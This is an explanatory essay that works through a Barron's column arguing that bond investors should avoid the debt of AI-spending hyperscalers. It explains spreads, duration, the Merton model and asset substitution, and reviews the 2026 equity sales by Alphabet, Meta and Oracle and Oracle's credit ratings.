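# Barron's case against owning the bonds of the big AI spenders

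## The column and the terms needed to follow it

In January 2026 the American investment weekly Barron's published *AI Bonds Could Devour The Credit Markets*, a column by Karishma Vanjani. It covers the debt of Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investors call these five companies hyperscalers because they run data centers on a very large scale. In 2025 the companies began to borrow heavily to build more data centers for artificial intelligence. Vanjani advised bond investors to avoid this debt and told anyone who wanted to bet on AI to buy shares instead.

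Vanjani covers markets for Barron's and earlier wrote about private-equity deals for the trade publication PE Hub, according to Talking Biz News. Dow Jones, which owns Barron's, sent the column out on its newswire on the evening of January 16, 2026. The Indian newspaper Mint then republished it under a blunter headline. Telecomlive, an Indian clipping site, has kept the opening paragraph and that headline, *AI bonds could devour credit markets. Let stock investors take the risk*, but doesn't credit Mint. In November 2025, Mint ran another Dow Jones story about the same borrowing, Goldfarb's *AI bond flood adds to market pressure* (2025), from the Wall Street Journal.

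The column is as much reporting as opinion. Vanjani quotes fund managers who dislike the bonds and one who had just bought some, and assumes the reader knows how bonds work. A reader who doesn't will miss much of the argument, which depends on the different ways a safe-looking bond can lose money.

### What a share and a bond promise

A company that needs outside money can sell shares or borrow. Somebody who buys $1,000 of its shares owns a small part of the business, but the directors don't have to pay a dividend, and in ten years the shares may be worth five times as much, or nothing. Somebody who buys a $1,000 bond has lent the company $1,000, and the company is legally bound to pay interest and to repay the loan on a set date, the bond's maturity. However profitable the company becomes, the lender receives only interest and principal (the sum lent), as the US Securities and Exchange Commission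 (SEC) stresses in *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin for private investors. In return, the company must pay the lender interest even in a bad year, when it is free to drop the dividend, and in a bankruptcy the bondholders' claim on its assets ranks ahead of the shareholders'.

The SEC gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 4%. The coupon is the fixed annual interest, $40 in this case, which most companies pay in two equal payments. The lender collects $400 in interest over the ten years and then gets the $1,000 back.

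Those payments stay the same, but the bond's price changes as investors trade it after the company has sold it. A buyer who pays $900 still collects $40 a year and gains $100 at maturity, for an annual return of 5.31%. A buyer who pays $1,100 loses $100 at maturity and earns only 2.84%. This annual return, which counts both the interest and the gap between purchase price and repayment, is the bond's yield. It moves in the opposite direction to the price.

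Investors compare a company's bond yield with that of a US Treasury bond of similar maturity because they treat the US government as practically certain to pay. The difference, called the spread, is the extra return lenders get for lending to the company instead of the government. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the Treasury bond yields 3.5% and the company's bond 4%, the spread is 50 basis points, or $5 a year on a $1,000 bond. IESE Insight (2026), a business school's magazine, reports that Meta sold 30-year bonds in October 2025 at a spread of 98 basis points. That is $9.80 a year on every $1,000 lent.

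Duration measures how much a bond's price moves when its yield changes, which depends mostly on how long the lender must wait for the money. FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, gives the working rule that a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The SEC's 4% bond, bought at face value, has a duration of about 8.2, so a rise in its yield from 4% to 5% should cost the owner about $82. (The exact loss is $78, because the rule treats the slightly curved relationship between price and yield as a straight line.) A 30-year bond with the same coupon has a duration of about 17, so the same rise in yield would cost its owner roughly twice as much. The hyperscalers have borrowed mostly for five years or more, and IESE Insight notes that their bonds have lengthened the duration of the overall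 investment-grade market.

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay in full and on time. On S&P Global's scale, which runs from AAA down to D, investment grade means BBB- or better. The equivalent cutoff at Moody's is Baa3. Anything lower is speculative grade, also called high yield or junk. The distinction matters because many funds have mandates to buy mostly investment-grade bonds. It has also been a fair guide to which companies default. Of the companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of that year, S&P Global (2025) found that all but one were speculative grade. All five hyperscalers were investment grade when Vanjani wrote.

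Ratings change slowly, so for a daily measure of credit risk, investors look at the prices of credit default swaps (CDS), which work much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays the seller an annual fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, it costs $10 a year to insure $1,000 of debt. According to Axios' *How to pick out the good kind of tech debt* (2025), the cost of insuring Oracle's debt tripled between September and late November 2025, while the cost of insuring Google's did not change.

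### Default risk, spread risk and rate risk

Default risk is the risk that the borrower fails to pay interest or principal. S&P Global counted 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024. Nearly 60% were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept new terms worth less than the old ones because they expect to lose more by refusing. Suppose the company behind the 4% bond defaults after three years and its lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar. The holder has collected $120 in interest and gets $400 back, which is $480 short of the original $1,000 in total.

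A bond can also lose value even if the borrower makes every payment on time. Spread risk is the risk that investors will demand a wider spread, which lowers the bond's price. In July 2026, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds, and within days the spread on the ten-year portion had widened by up to 7 basis points, as 李 reported in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, an article on Wall Street's "indigestion" for a Chinese financial news site. A banker at J.P. Morgan attributed the weakness in such bonds to the size and speed of the new sales. For a bond with a duration near 8, a widening of 7 basis points costs the holder between $5 and $6 per $1,000. The loss is small, but it is more than half of what Meta's lenders earn in a year from their spread of 98 basis points.

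Rate risk comes from the Treasury market. When Treasury yields rise, other yields tend to rise with them, and existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the subject gives the example of a ten-year Treasury bond with a 3% coupon, bought for $1,000. A year later, market rates are 4% and the bond sells for $925, even though the government has missed no payment and nobody expects it to.

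Since a company's yield is the Treasury yield plus the spread, one line covers both kinds of price loss:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × (change in Treasury yield + change in spread)

A half-point rise in either the Treasury yield or the spread lowers the price of the 4% bond by about $41. When the Treasury yield causes the loss, the owner of a Treasury bond with the same duration suffers it too. Rate risk is therefore a reason to avoid the hyperscalers' bonds only if the alternative is a bond of shorter duration. An argument for avoiding these five borrowers in particular has to rest on default risk or spread risk.

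An investor who keeps the bond to maturity gets the full $1,000 back, provided the company pays, and can ignore price changes in the meantime. A mutual fund can't ignore them, because it has to value its holdings every day and may have to sell some when its own investors withdraw money.

Default risk and spread risk are hard to tell apart in a market price. Quartz reported that the spread on Oracle's five-year bonds doubled to 104 basis points within about two months from mid-September 2025. Some of that increase reflected fear that Oracle might fail to pay, and some reflected the supply of new bonds. Even CDS prices, the usual gauge of default risk, reflect both. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, wrote in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that the hyperscalers' CDS prices rose because of the volume of debt supply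 as well as uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off. So a jump in the price of insuring a company's debt is weaker evidence of trouble at the company than it looks.

### Why companies with so much cash began to borrow

Until 2025, the big technology companies were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market. They paid for their data centers with cash from their businesses. In the last four months of 2025, they sold about $90 billion of bonds.

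In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) attribute the change to the amount the companies were investing. They point out that the companies' free cash flow, the operating cash left after investment, had fallen below the investment itself. More than half of the operating cash was therefore going into data centers and other long-lived assets, but some was still left over. Bank of America's analysts accordingly thought the companies could have kept paying for their near-term investment in cash. They believed the companies borrowed to keep their finances flexible and to get cheaper capital, as Ma (2025) reports in *AI hyperscalers have room for 'elevated debt issuance'*. Oracle was the exception. The analysts expected its investment to exceed its operating cash until 2029, so it had to get the rest of the money elsewhere.

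The big AI spenders have sold bonds rather than new shares largely because debt is cheaper. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, told Quartz for *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story* that debt costs a company roughly half what equity does. Shareholders are paid last, so they want a higher expected return. New shares would also have diluted the existing owners, and Aldasoro and colleagues add that the prices of AI shares were volatile, which makes a large sale hard to time. A bond spreads the cost of a data center over the years in which the company will use it, and leaves any profit above the interest bill to existing shareholders. That gives shareholders good reason to like the borrowing, and Vanjani's complaint on behalf of lenders starts from the same point.

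### Five premises and a conclusion

Vanjani makes the case through figures and interviews rather than a formal argument. The steps below set it out in order, ending with the conclusion.

1. Shareholders get the gains if AI succeeds. Bondholders can expect their interest, their money back and perhaps a little appreciation, and they carry a risk, "however small", of losing everything in a default.
2. Default is unlikely. Four of the five companies owe well under one year's EBITDA, a common measure of earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Oracle stands apart: it owes about four years' worth, and late in 2025 the market's gauge of its default risk reached a 16-year high.
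3. The coming supply of bonds is more than the market can hold. Nate Liddle, an analyst at the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle, thinks that the companies' balance sheets have room for much more debt and that the market lacks the capacity to take it.
4. Sectors that grew fast in the bond market have ended badly for lenders. Vanjani's examples are telecom companies in the early 2000s, home builders in the middle of that decade, and oil and gas producers after 2014.
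5. The extra yield does not make up for these risks.
6. Bond investors should therefore avoid the hyperscalers' debt, and anyone enthusiastic about AI should "stick to the stock market".

Premise 5 is the least explicit. Vanjani lists the yields of January 2026 and grants that they were high enough to attract fund managers who wanted to beat their benchmarks, but doesn't calculate what yield would have compensated for the risk. The advice still depends on this premise, because a bond with a known risk is a bad purchase only at some prices. Without a claim about the price, the argument would show only that these bonds carry risks, which is true of every corporate bond.

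Premises 1 and 3 are separate arguments. Premise 1 is about default. Because a lender's gains are capped, lending is a poor bargain if there is a real chance of not being repaid, but according to premise 2 this chance is small for four of the five companies. Premise 3 is about the supply of bonds, and Vanjani writes that "it's that flood -- and not default risks" that worries many analysts. If companies offer more bonds than investors want at today's spread, the spread has to widen until enough buyers come forward, and everyone who bought earlier takes a loss on paper. This would happen even if all five companies were certain to pay. Evidence that Microsoft is in no danger of default therefore seriously weakens only premise 1, and evidence that buyers are still plentiful seriously weakens only premise 3.

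The two arguments also lead to different decisions. An investor who accepts the supply argument has a reason to wait, and perhaps to buy once spreads have widened. The argument about capped gains applies for as long as the company might fail, so waiting alone doesn't address it, and only a higher yield can compensate the investor for that risk.

Premise 4 fits awkwardly between them. The precedents are cases of default, which sit oddly with the premise that default is unlikely. In Vanjani's telling, the energy boom went on until the companies couldn't pay investors back. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to read premise 4 as a warning about what heavy borrowing does over time. Four of the companies are safe because they owe so little, but they will owe more. Robert Cohen, who leads the developed-market credit team at the investment firm DoubleLine, holds something like this view.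 Cohen told Vanjani that excessive risks can build up when a sector goes from very small to very large, and had earlier told Barbuscia, of Reuters, that data-center borrowing could become a material risk to the high-grade market. On this reading, the supply of bonds is the first problem, and default becomes a danger only later, if at all.

The conclusion goes further than most of the professionals in the column do. Vanjani reports that Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan were "underweight" technology bonds, meaning they recommended holding some, but a smaller share than the market index does. Janet Rilling, a senior portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, had bought bonds from both Meta and Oracle, reasoning that some of the AI spending would be wasted and that a manager's job is to pick the winners. Even the skeptics favored other bonds rather than shares.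 Ed Al-Hussainy of Columbia Threadneedle preferred mortgage-backed securities from government-linked issuers such as Ginnie Mae, and Ryan Jungk of Newfleet Asset Management favored the bonds of banks, which had plenty of capital and less need to borrow in 2026. Only premise 1 supports the advice to bet on AI through shares, so that advice depends on how the gains and losses are actually divided between these companies' shareholders and their lenders.

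## How gains and losses are split between stockholders and bondholders

Vanjani is right that shareholders' gains have no limit, while lenders earn a fixed return and can lose everything. How much this matters to a lender depends on how large the company's debt is relative to its value.

### What each side gets when the debt falls due

Consider a company with a single debt, which it must repay on a single date. Let V be the value of its assets on that date and D the amount it owes, interest included. If V is greater than D, the lenders get D and the shareholders keep the rest. If V is smaller, the company defaults and the lenders take whatever there is. The shareholders then get nothing, but they don't have to make up the shortfall, because the law limits their loss to what they paid for their shares. In symbols:

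lenders get min(V, D)

shareholders get max(V − D, 0)

The two amounts always add up to V. The table shows the split for a company that owes 80 and for one that owes 10.

| Value of assets | Debt of 80: lenders get | Debt of 80: shareholders get | Debt of 10: lenders get | Debt of 10: shareholders get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 140 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 130 |

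Lenders gain nothing when a company's assets rise from 100 to 140, whether it owes 80 or 10. But a fall to 40 costs them half their money if the company owes 80, and nothing if it owes 10. They would lose everything only if the assets became worthless, which is rare even in bankruptcy.

In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), the economist Robert Merton showed that these payoffs are the payoffs of options. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a set date. Shareholders hold, in effect, a call option on the company's assets at a price of D: when the debt falls due they can pay D and keep the assets, or walk away. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, and it appears when the lenders' payoff is written another way:

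min(V, D) = D − max(D − V, 0)

The first term on the right is a safe bond, which pays D whatever happens. The second is a put option that the lenders have sold to the shareholders. If the assets are worth less than D, the shareholders can hand them over to the lenders instead of repaying the debt. In this model, the spread on a corporate bond is the fee lenders collect for selling the put.

An option becomes more valuable when the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, because its owner profits from swings in one direction and can ignore those in the other. Greater risk therefore makes the shares more valuable and the bonds less so, even if the company's assets are worth no more in total. Merton put a number on this with the option formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a year earlier:

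value of the shares = V₀N(d₁) − De^(−rT)N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V₀/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V₀ is the value of the assets today, T is the number of years until the debt is due, r is the interest rate on safe bonds, and σ is the standard deviation of the assets' annual return (their volatility). N is the cumulative normal distribution. The bonds are worth V₀ minus the value of the shares.

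Suppose the assets are worth 100 today, the debt falls due in five years, safe bonds yield 4% and volatility is 25%. For a company that owes 80, the formula gives a fair spread of about 183 basis points. If the managers then move into a riskier business and volatility rises to 40%, the fair spread rises to about 489 basis points. Lenders who accepted the lower spread lose about 8.5, and the shareholders gain that amount. For a company that owes 10, the same rise in volatility raises the fair spread from almost zero to about 4 basis points.

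This simple model leaves out the costs of bankruptcy and the fact that real companies have many debts, which they refinance as they go. It also tends to give spreads well below those that safe companies actually pay, partly because investors want compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell quickly. The model is more useful for showing who gains from extra risk than for pricing a particular bond.

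### Gambling with the lenders' money

Lenders face the risk that shareholders, or managers acting for them, will swap safe assets for risky ones after the two sides have agreed on an interest rate. Economists call this asset substitution. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a founding paper on conflicts of interest inside companies.

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and can stake them on a project that will leave it with either 140 or 40, with equal odds. The average outcome is 90, a loss of 10, so a company without debt would refuse the project.

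If the company owes 80, the shareholders' stake is worth 20 without the project. With it, they have an even chance of getting 60 or nothing, worth 30 on average. The lenders, who would have got 80 for certain, now have an even chance of getting 80 or 40, worth 60 on average. On average, the shareholders gain 10 and the lenders lose 20, so the project destroys 10 overall.

If the company owes 10, the lenders get their 10 whether the project succeeds or fails. The shareholders' stake falls from 90 to an average of 80, so they bear the whole loss and have good reason to reject the project.

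With a debt of 60, the shareholders' stake is worth 40 with or without the project. If the debt is between 40 and 60, the lenders would lose money if the project failed, but the shareholders would still turn it down out of self-interest. Shareholders have an incentive to gamble at the lenders' expense only when the debt is above 60.

A project can also be good for the company and bad for its lenders. If success would leave the company with 170 instead of 140, the average outcome would be 105 and the project would be worth doing. But the value of a claim held by lenders owed 80 would still fall to 60, because the extra 30 would all go to shareholders. This version of the argument suits Vanjani best because a lender to a heavily indebted company can object to the spending even while believing that AI will probably pay off.

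How far this applies to the hyperscalers depends on how much they owe. Vanjani put Microsoft's debt at 0.22 times its annual EBITDA and Oracle's at 4.1 times. To apply the example, though, it is more useful to compare debt with the value of the whole business. Gerut's Fortune article *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (2026) put Alphabet's total obligations, including leases that had not started yet, at about 3.4% of its $3.6 trillion stock market value. Alphabet and Microsoft are therefore much closer to the company that owes 10 than to the one that owes 80. If their data centers turn out to be a waste of money, their shareholders will bear nearly all of the loss.

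Oracle is harder to classify. Gerut reports borrowings of about $124 billion and more than $248 billion of commitments to data-center leases that had not begun. Moody's rated the company Baa2 in March 2026, two steps above junk. A rating can't show whether Oracle has passed the point where its shareholders gain from a bad gamble. But losses from a failed investment on the scale Oracle plans could plausibly reach its lenders, who could reasonably worry about the conflict that Jensen and Meckling described.

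Vanjani applies the complaint to all five companies and ends the column by contrasting their "speculative" spending with the "safety, certainty and frugality" that bond investors require. Ryan Jungk, the Newfleet manager who prefers bank bonds, similarly told Vanjani that lenders don't want extra risk and extra reward from their highest-quality borrowers.

Spending too little on AI is also a risk for bondholders, though. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a bond that matures in 100 years, and even a 30-year lender needs the company to survive several changes in technology. If AI replaces web search as people now use it, a Google that had chosen not to build data centers might have much less money to repay its lenders.

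### Every corporate bond has a capped gain

The formula min(V, D) applies to the bonds of a supermarket or a railroad as well as to Meta's, so premise 1 is not specific to the hyperscalers without some further fact about them.

The premise also fits badly with the column's recommendations. Vanjani reports that bank bonds are "almost universally loved on Wall Street", yet banks borrow far more heavily than any of the hyperscalers. In the terms of the example, a typical large bank owes about 90 for every 100 of assets. Its lenders rely on regulators to stop it from gambling, and many of its assets are loans to people who usually repay. Those may be good reasons to prefer bank bonds, but the way gains and losses are split between shareholders and lenders is not.

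The argument so far leaves out whether bondholders earn enough interest for the risks they bear. Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to foresee asset substitution and demand a higher interest rate in advance, so that shareholders would bear the cost in the end. A lender who has charged enough for the put has no grievance when the company takes risks. Investors did charge Oracle much more than Microsoft. In January 2026, by Vanjani's figures, Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded 1.61 percentage points more than Treasuries, while Microsoft's yielded only 0.05 points more. Anders Persson, the chief investment officer of the asset manager Nuveen, similarly told Gerut that what matters is whether the bonds pay enough for the full range of risks the companies are taking.

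Premise 1 better supports Vanjani's advice to bet on AI through shares. But most people who buy Microsoft's bonds want a dependable income rather than a bet on AI, and shares can't replace bonds for that purpose. Shareholders in the low-debt companies bear nearly all of the risk, so an investor who sells the bonds to buy the shares takes on the danger the column warns about.

Shareholders can also lose money long before lenders are in danger. Mohit Mittal, a chief investment officer at the bond manager Pimco, told Gerut that investors tend to pay a lower multiple of earnings for companies that own a lot of physical assets. If investors come to see Alphabet or Meta that way, its share price could fall even if profits hold up.

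### What protects the lenders

Bondholders' main protection is the equity beneath the debt. If a company has assets worth $100 and owes $10, the assets have to lose 90% of their value before the lenders lose anything. Share prices can fall quickly, so this cushion is less secure than it looks when they are high, but Alphabet's was worth trillions of dollars when Gerut wrote.

The cushion works because lenders are paid before shareholders, a rule called seniority, but this rule gives a bondholder no priority over other lenders. Large technology companies' bonds are usually unsecured, which means that no particular building or machine backs them. In a bankruptcy, their owners would share what was left with the company's other unsecured creditors, including landlords. Moody's counted $662 billion of data-center leases that the five hyperscalers had signed but not yet started, compared with roughly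 $420 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Persson told Gerut that Nuveen has to view such leases as debt because they are "commitments that they have to honor".

New borrowing can therefore hurt old lenders. If the company that owes 10 and has assets of 100 borrows another 70 on equal terms to buy back its own shares, it still has assets of 100 but now owes 80. If it then takes the gamble and ends up with 40, it can repay only half of what it owes, and the original lenders get 5 instead of 10, even though their loan was perfectly safe when they made it.

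Lenders can guard against this with covenants, which are promises in the bond contract that restrict what the borrower may do. A strict covenant might cap the leverage ratio, or forbid dividends and buybacks while debt is high. Junk bonds often have covenants like these, but investment-grade bonds typically have much weaker ones. Those may stop the company from pledging its most important property to another lender unless the bondholders get the same security, and they usually require any company that takes over the borrower to take over its debt. They rarely limit the company's total borrowing.

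The hyperscalers' lenders appear to have little protection of this sort. Amazon has said for years in its annual reports that its notes carry no financial covenants, so the holders couldn't object merely because its leverage ratio doubled. Whatever Alphabet's contracts contain, they didn't prevent it from increasing its long-term debt from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025.

The companies still have reasons to treat lenders well. A company that expects to sell bonds every few months will pay higher interest on the next ones if it has harmed the owners of the last ones, and a lower credit rating would raise its costs for years. This restrains a company that needs the bond market, but it gives lenders no contractual right, and it is weakest when a company is in so much trouble that nobody will lend to it anyway. The lack of covenants matters little today for the companies with low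 debt, but it matters more over the life of a 30-year bond, because the lender is relying on the decisions of future managers.

### The share sales of 2026

When Vanjani wrote, the hyperscalers were paying for data centers with their own cash and debt, and lenders were taking on part of the new risk. During 2026 some of them also asked shareholders for money. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* cites S&P Global Market Intelligence data showing that the five companies had sold nearly $302 billion of shares and bonds by July 22.

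Oracle was the first to announce its plans, saying in February that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year through a mix of debt and equity. Oracle is the most indebted of the five, and lenders welcomed its promise to sell shares as well as bonds.

Alphabet had much less need to reassure anyone, but on June 1 it announced plans to sell $80 billion of equity to help pay for AI computing (Alphabet, 2026). Demand was strong enough to raise the total to $90 billion within days. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Alphabet, gives the final amounts in *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). The public bought $20.7 billion of ordinary shares and $19.3 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, and the investment group Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of ordinary shares privately. Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a dividend for a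 few years and then turns into ordinary shares. Its owners rank behind bondholders, so it helps protect lenders from losses.

The other $40 billion is an at-the-market program, which lets Alphabet sell shares gradually at the market price. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the company intends to use the proceeds mainly to change how it pays the taxes due when employees receive share awards. The $90 billion headline figure therefore overstates the new money for data centers. The sales Alphabet completed in June came to $50 billion.

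Alphabet also stopped buying back its shares, at least for a time. A buyback takes cash out of the company without reducing its debts, which leaves lenders less protected. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, though it had bought some back a year earlier. It had little cash to spare, since it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. This was its second straight quarter of negative free cash flow.

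In the same three months, Alphabet sold a further $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds. Shareholders supplied about 30% of the new money and lenders the rest, so shareholders were far from taking over the financing. Alphabet's total assets rose from $595.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $1,003.3 billion by the end of September. The added assets protect lenders only as far as they keep their value, and much of the money was going into AI chips and servers that will age quickly.

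Meta followed in late October, offering $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and 250 million depositary shares, each representing a small fraction of a share of mandatory convertible preferred stock. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) reports that by the time Meta set the prices, it had increased the ordinary shares to $25 billion, alongside $12.5 billion of preferred stock. Meta also wants an at-the-market program of up to $60 billion, which could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026).

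Meta will receive most of the $37.5 billion later than the announcement suggested. It sold the ordinary shares through forward contracts with units of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. The banks placed 40 million shares with investors at $625 each, but Meta receives the money only when it settles the contracts. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports expected proceeds of about $24.9 billion and a settlement deadline of November 19, 2027. The sale would give lenders a larger cushion against losses only once Meta receives the cash.

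Meta has also made it easier to issue shares in the future. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders filed with the SEC on October 21, describes a new class of nonvoting stock that the company can use to raise capital from January 2027. Holding companies bearing the names of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, control about 56% of the votes and approved the change. A founder who wants to keep control has a reason to prefer debt to new voting shares, but nonvoting shares largely remove that reason.

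How much such sales help lenders depends on how much danger the lenders were in. The company in the earlier example owes 80 and has already taken the gamble, so its assets will be worth 140 or 40. If it sells 30 of new shares and keeps the cash, the assets will be worth 170 or 70. The lenders will then get 80 or 70, an average of 75 instead of 60. Their gain of 15 is half of what the new shareholders paid. The economist Stewart Myers described this effect, now known as debt overhang, in 1977. It is why shareholders of heavily indebted companies often resist putting in more money, even when the company has a good use for it.

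At the company that owes 10, the lenders were going to get their 10 anyway, so the new money stays with the shareholders. Alphabet is close to this position. The $50 billion of stock it sold in June was less than 2% of the $3.6 trillion market value that Gerut cites, and it made Alphabet's already very safe bonds only slightly safer. The sale helped lenders mainly by reducing the amount the company needed to borrow. Oracle's lenders stand to gain much more from each dollar of new equity, so Oracle's shareholders have more reason to want the next dollar to come from bonds.

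## How likely the five companies are to default

Vanjani's premise that default is unlikely rests on the companies' leverage ratios. In January 2026 Microsoft's ratio was 0.22, meaning its debt equaled about 2.6 months of EBITDA. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each owed roughly six to seven months' worth.

These ratios are out of date because every company except Microsoft has sold bonds since. The table lists them beside newer figures, mostly from *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?*, an August 2026 Advisor Perspectives article by the portfolio manager Michael Lebowitz. Moody's rating of Oracle dates from November.

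| Company | Debt ÷ EBITDA, January 2026 | Months of EBITDA | Debt ÷ equity, August 2026 | S&P | Moody's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.22 | 2.6 | 0.30 | AAA | Aaa |
| Alphabet | 0.49 | 5.9 | 0.18 | AA+ | Aa2 |
| Amazon | 0.56 | 6.7 | 0.51 | AA | A1 |
| Meta | 0.57 | 6.8 | 0.36 | AA- | Aa3 |
| Oracle | 4.1 | 49 | about 4 | BBB- | Baa2 |

The debt-to-equity ratio compares debt with the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts, so it isn't an update of the leverage ratio. By this measure, Oracle was still far from the other four in August, when the S&P 500 average was about 0.80. Analysts also calculate leverage in different ways. After Oracle's quarter to November 2025, CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* put the company's net leverage, which subtracts cash from debt, at 2.8.

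### What EBITDA leaves out

Microsoft would need more than 2.6 months to repay its debt, because its EBITDA also has to cover other expenses, including taxes and new equipment. Lenders like EBITDA because it ignores depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Depreciation uses no cash this year because the company paid for the equipment earlier. Ignoring it is reasonable for a software company with few machines, but much less so for a company that spends most of its income on servers and will have to replace them within several years.

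Suppose a company has EBITDA of 100 and debt of 50, for a leverage ratio of 0.5. It pays 15 in interest and taxes and spends 125 on data centers. If it borrows the missing 40, its debt rises to 90. If EBITDA grows by 30% the following year, the ratio rises only to 0.69. If EBITDA doesn't grow, the ratio is 0.9 and the company still has to pay for the next year's construction. A low ratio can therefore rise quickly when spending is this high, especially if the new data centers don't earn money.

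So far the companies' earnings have grown enough to keep their ratio of debt to EBITDA from rising sharply. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, calculates that the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion, or $1.13 of new debt for every extra dollar of annual EBITDA. This is higher than the ratio any of the four stronger companies had in January, so if debt and EBITDA keep growing in this proportion, those companies' leverage will rise, but only toward 1.13 times annual EBITDA.

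Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco. The firm's portfolios may hold these companies' bonds, so it has an interest in how other investors see them. Brill says Invesco is holding back cash to buy more as prices fall, which gives it some reason to welcome bad news too.

Brill expects the companies' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If the companies borrowed the full $200 billion, the new debt would equal more than half of what they have taken on since 2024. The forecast assumes that capital spending grows more slowly and that EBITDA grows 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double EBITDA. Brill thinks the main credit risk is that the companies will build more than customers want.

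### Cash and ratings in late 2026

The five companies' capital budgets for 2026 totaled between $725 billion and $770 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives, up from less than $100 billion in 2021. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet had its first negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, Axios reported. Amazon's free cash flow was barely positive in July, according to Quirke (2026) in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*.

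The rating agencies have nonetheless kept the four stronger companies high in investment grade, and Moody's upgraded Meta during the year. Moody's analysts wrote in July that credit metrics were "still very strong for most of these companies", though they saw a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets.

Their calm is easier to understand after separating the cash a company earns from the cash it chooses to invest. Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026. It ended 2025 with $46.5 billion of long-term debt, and Brill counts roughly $80 billion of bond sales in 2026. If it had repaid none of this debt, it would owe about $127 billion, or nine months of operating cash at the third quarter's rate. Alphabet has signed leases and ordered chips, so it couldn't stop building overnight. But it could slow down and repay its lenders from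 a business that is already very profitable, which a company whose operations lose money couldn't do.

### Why Oracle is different

Oracle is also profitable, but it earns much less relative to what it owes and plans to spend. Oracle (2026) stated in its annual report that its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash in the fiscal year to May 2026, while its capital spending was $55.7 billion. Its free cash flow was therefore minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion a year earlier.

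Free cash flow was better the next quarter, at minus $5.4 billion. But according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*, operating cash included $11.4 billion of customer prepayments with a significant financing component. Customers had paid well before Oracle delivered the computing, which is a little like lending it money. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion.

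S&P Global cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9, 2026. S&P had underestimated how much Oracle would invest, and Quirke reports that the agency now expects Oracle to run a cash deficit of roughly $42 billion in fiscal 2027. About half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue came from OpenAI, which S&P described as a key credit risk. Moody's has been more lenient, confirming its Baa2 rating on November 2 but keeping the outlook negative, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a notice on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

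On a call with investors, S&P's analysts said that Oracle's credit metrics were not investment grade at the time. They kept the rating at investment grade because they expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years, but they called Oracle a "show me" story. S&P could cut the rating again if Oracle's debt grows faster than its EBITDA or if free cash flow is not positive in 2028.

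Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) that the forecasts behind S&P's rating decision are hard to believe. He notes that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise by only 271%. For both to happen, the average interest cost per dollar of debt would have to fall by about 28%, just as the company becomes a riskier borrower.

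There may be innocent explanations, since accounting rules let companies add some construction interest to the cost of the building, and debt sold late in a year incurs little interest that year. Koharki's broader objection is harder to answer, because 2028 is the only year from 2025 onward in which S&P forecasts positive free cash flow, and the rating depends on that forecast.

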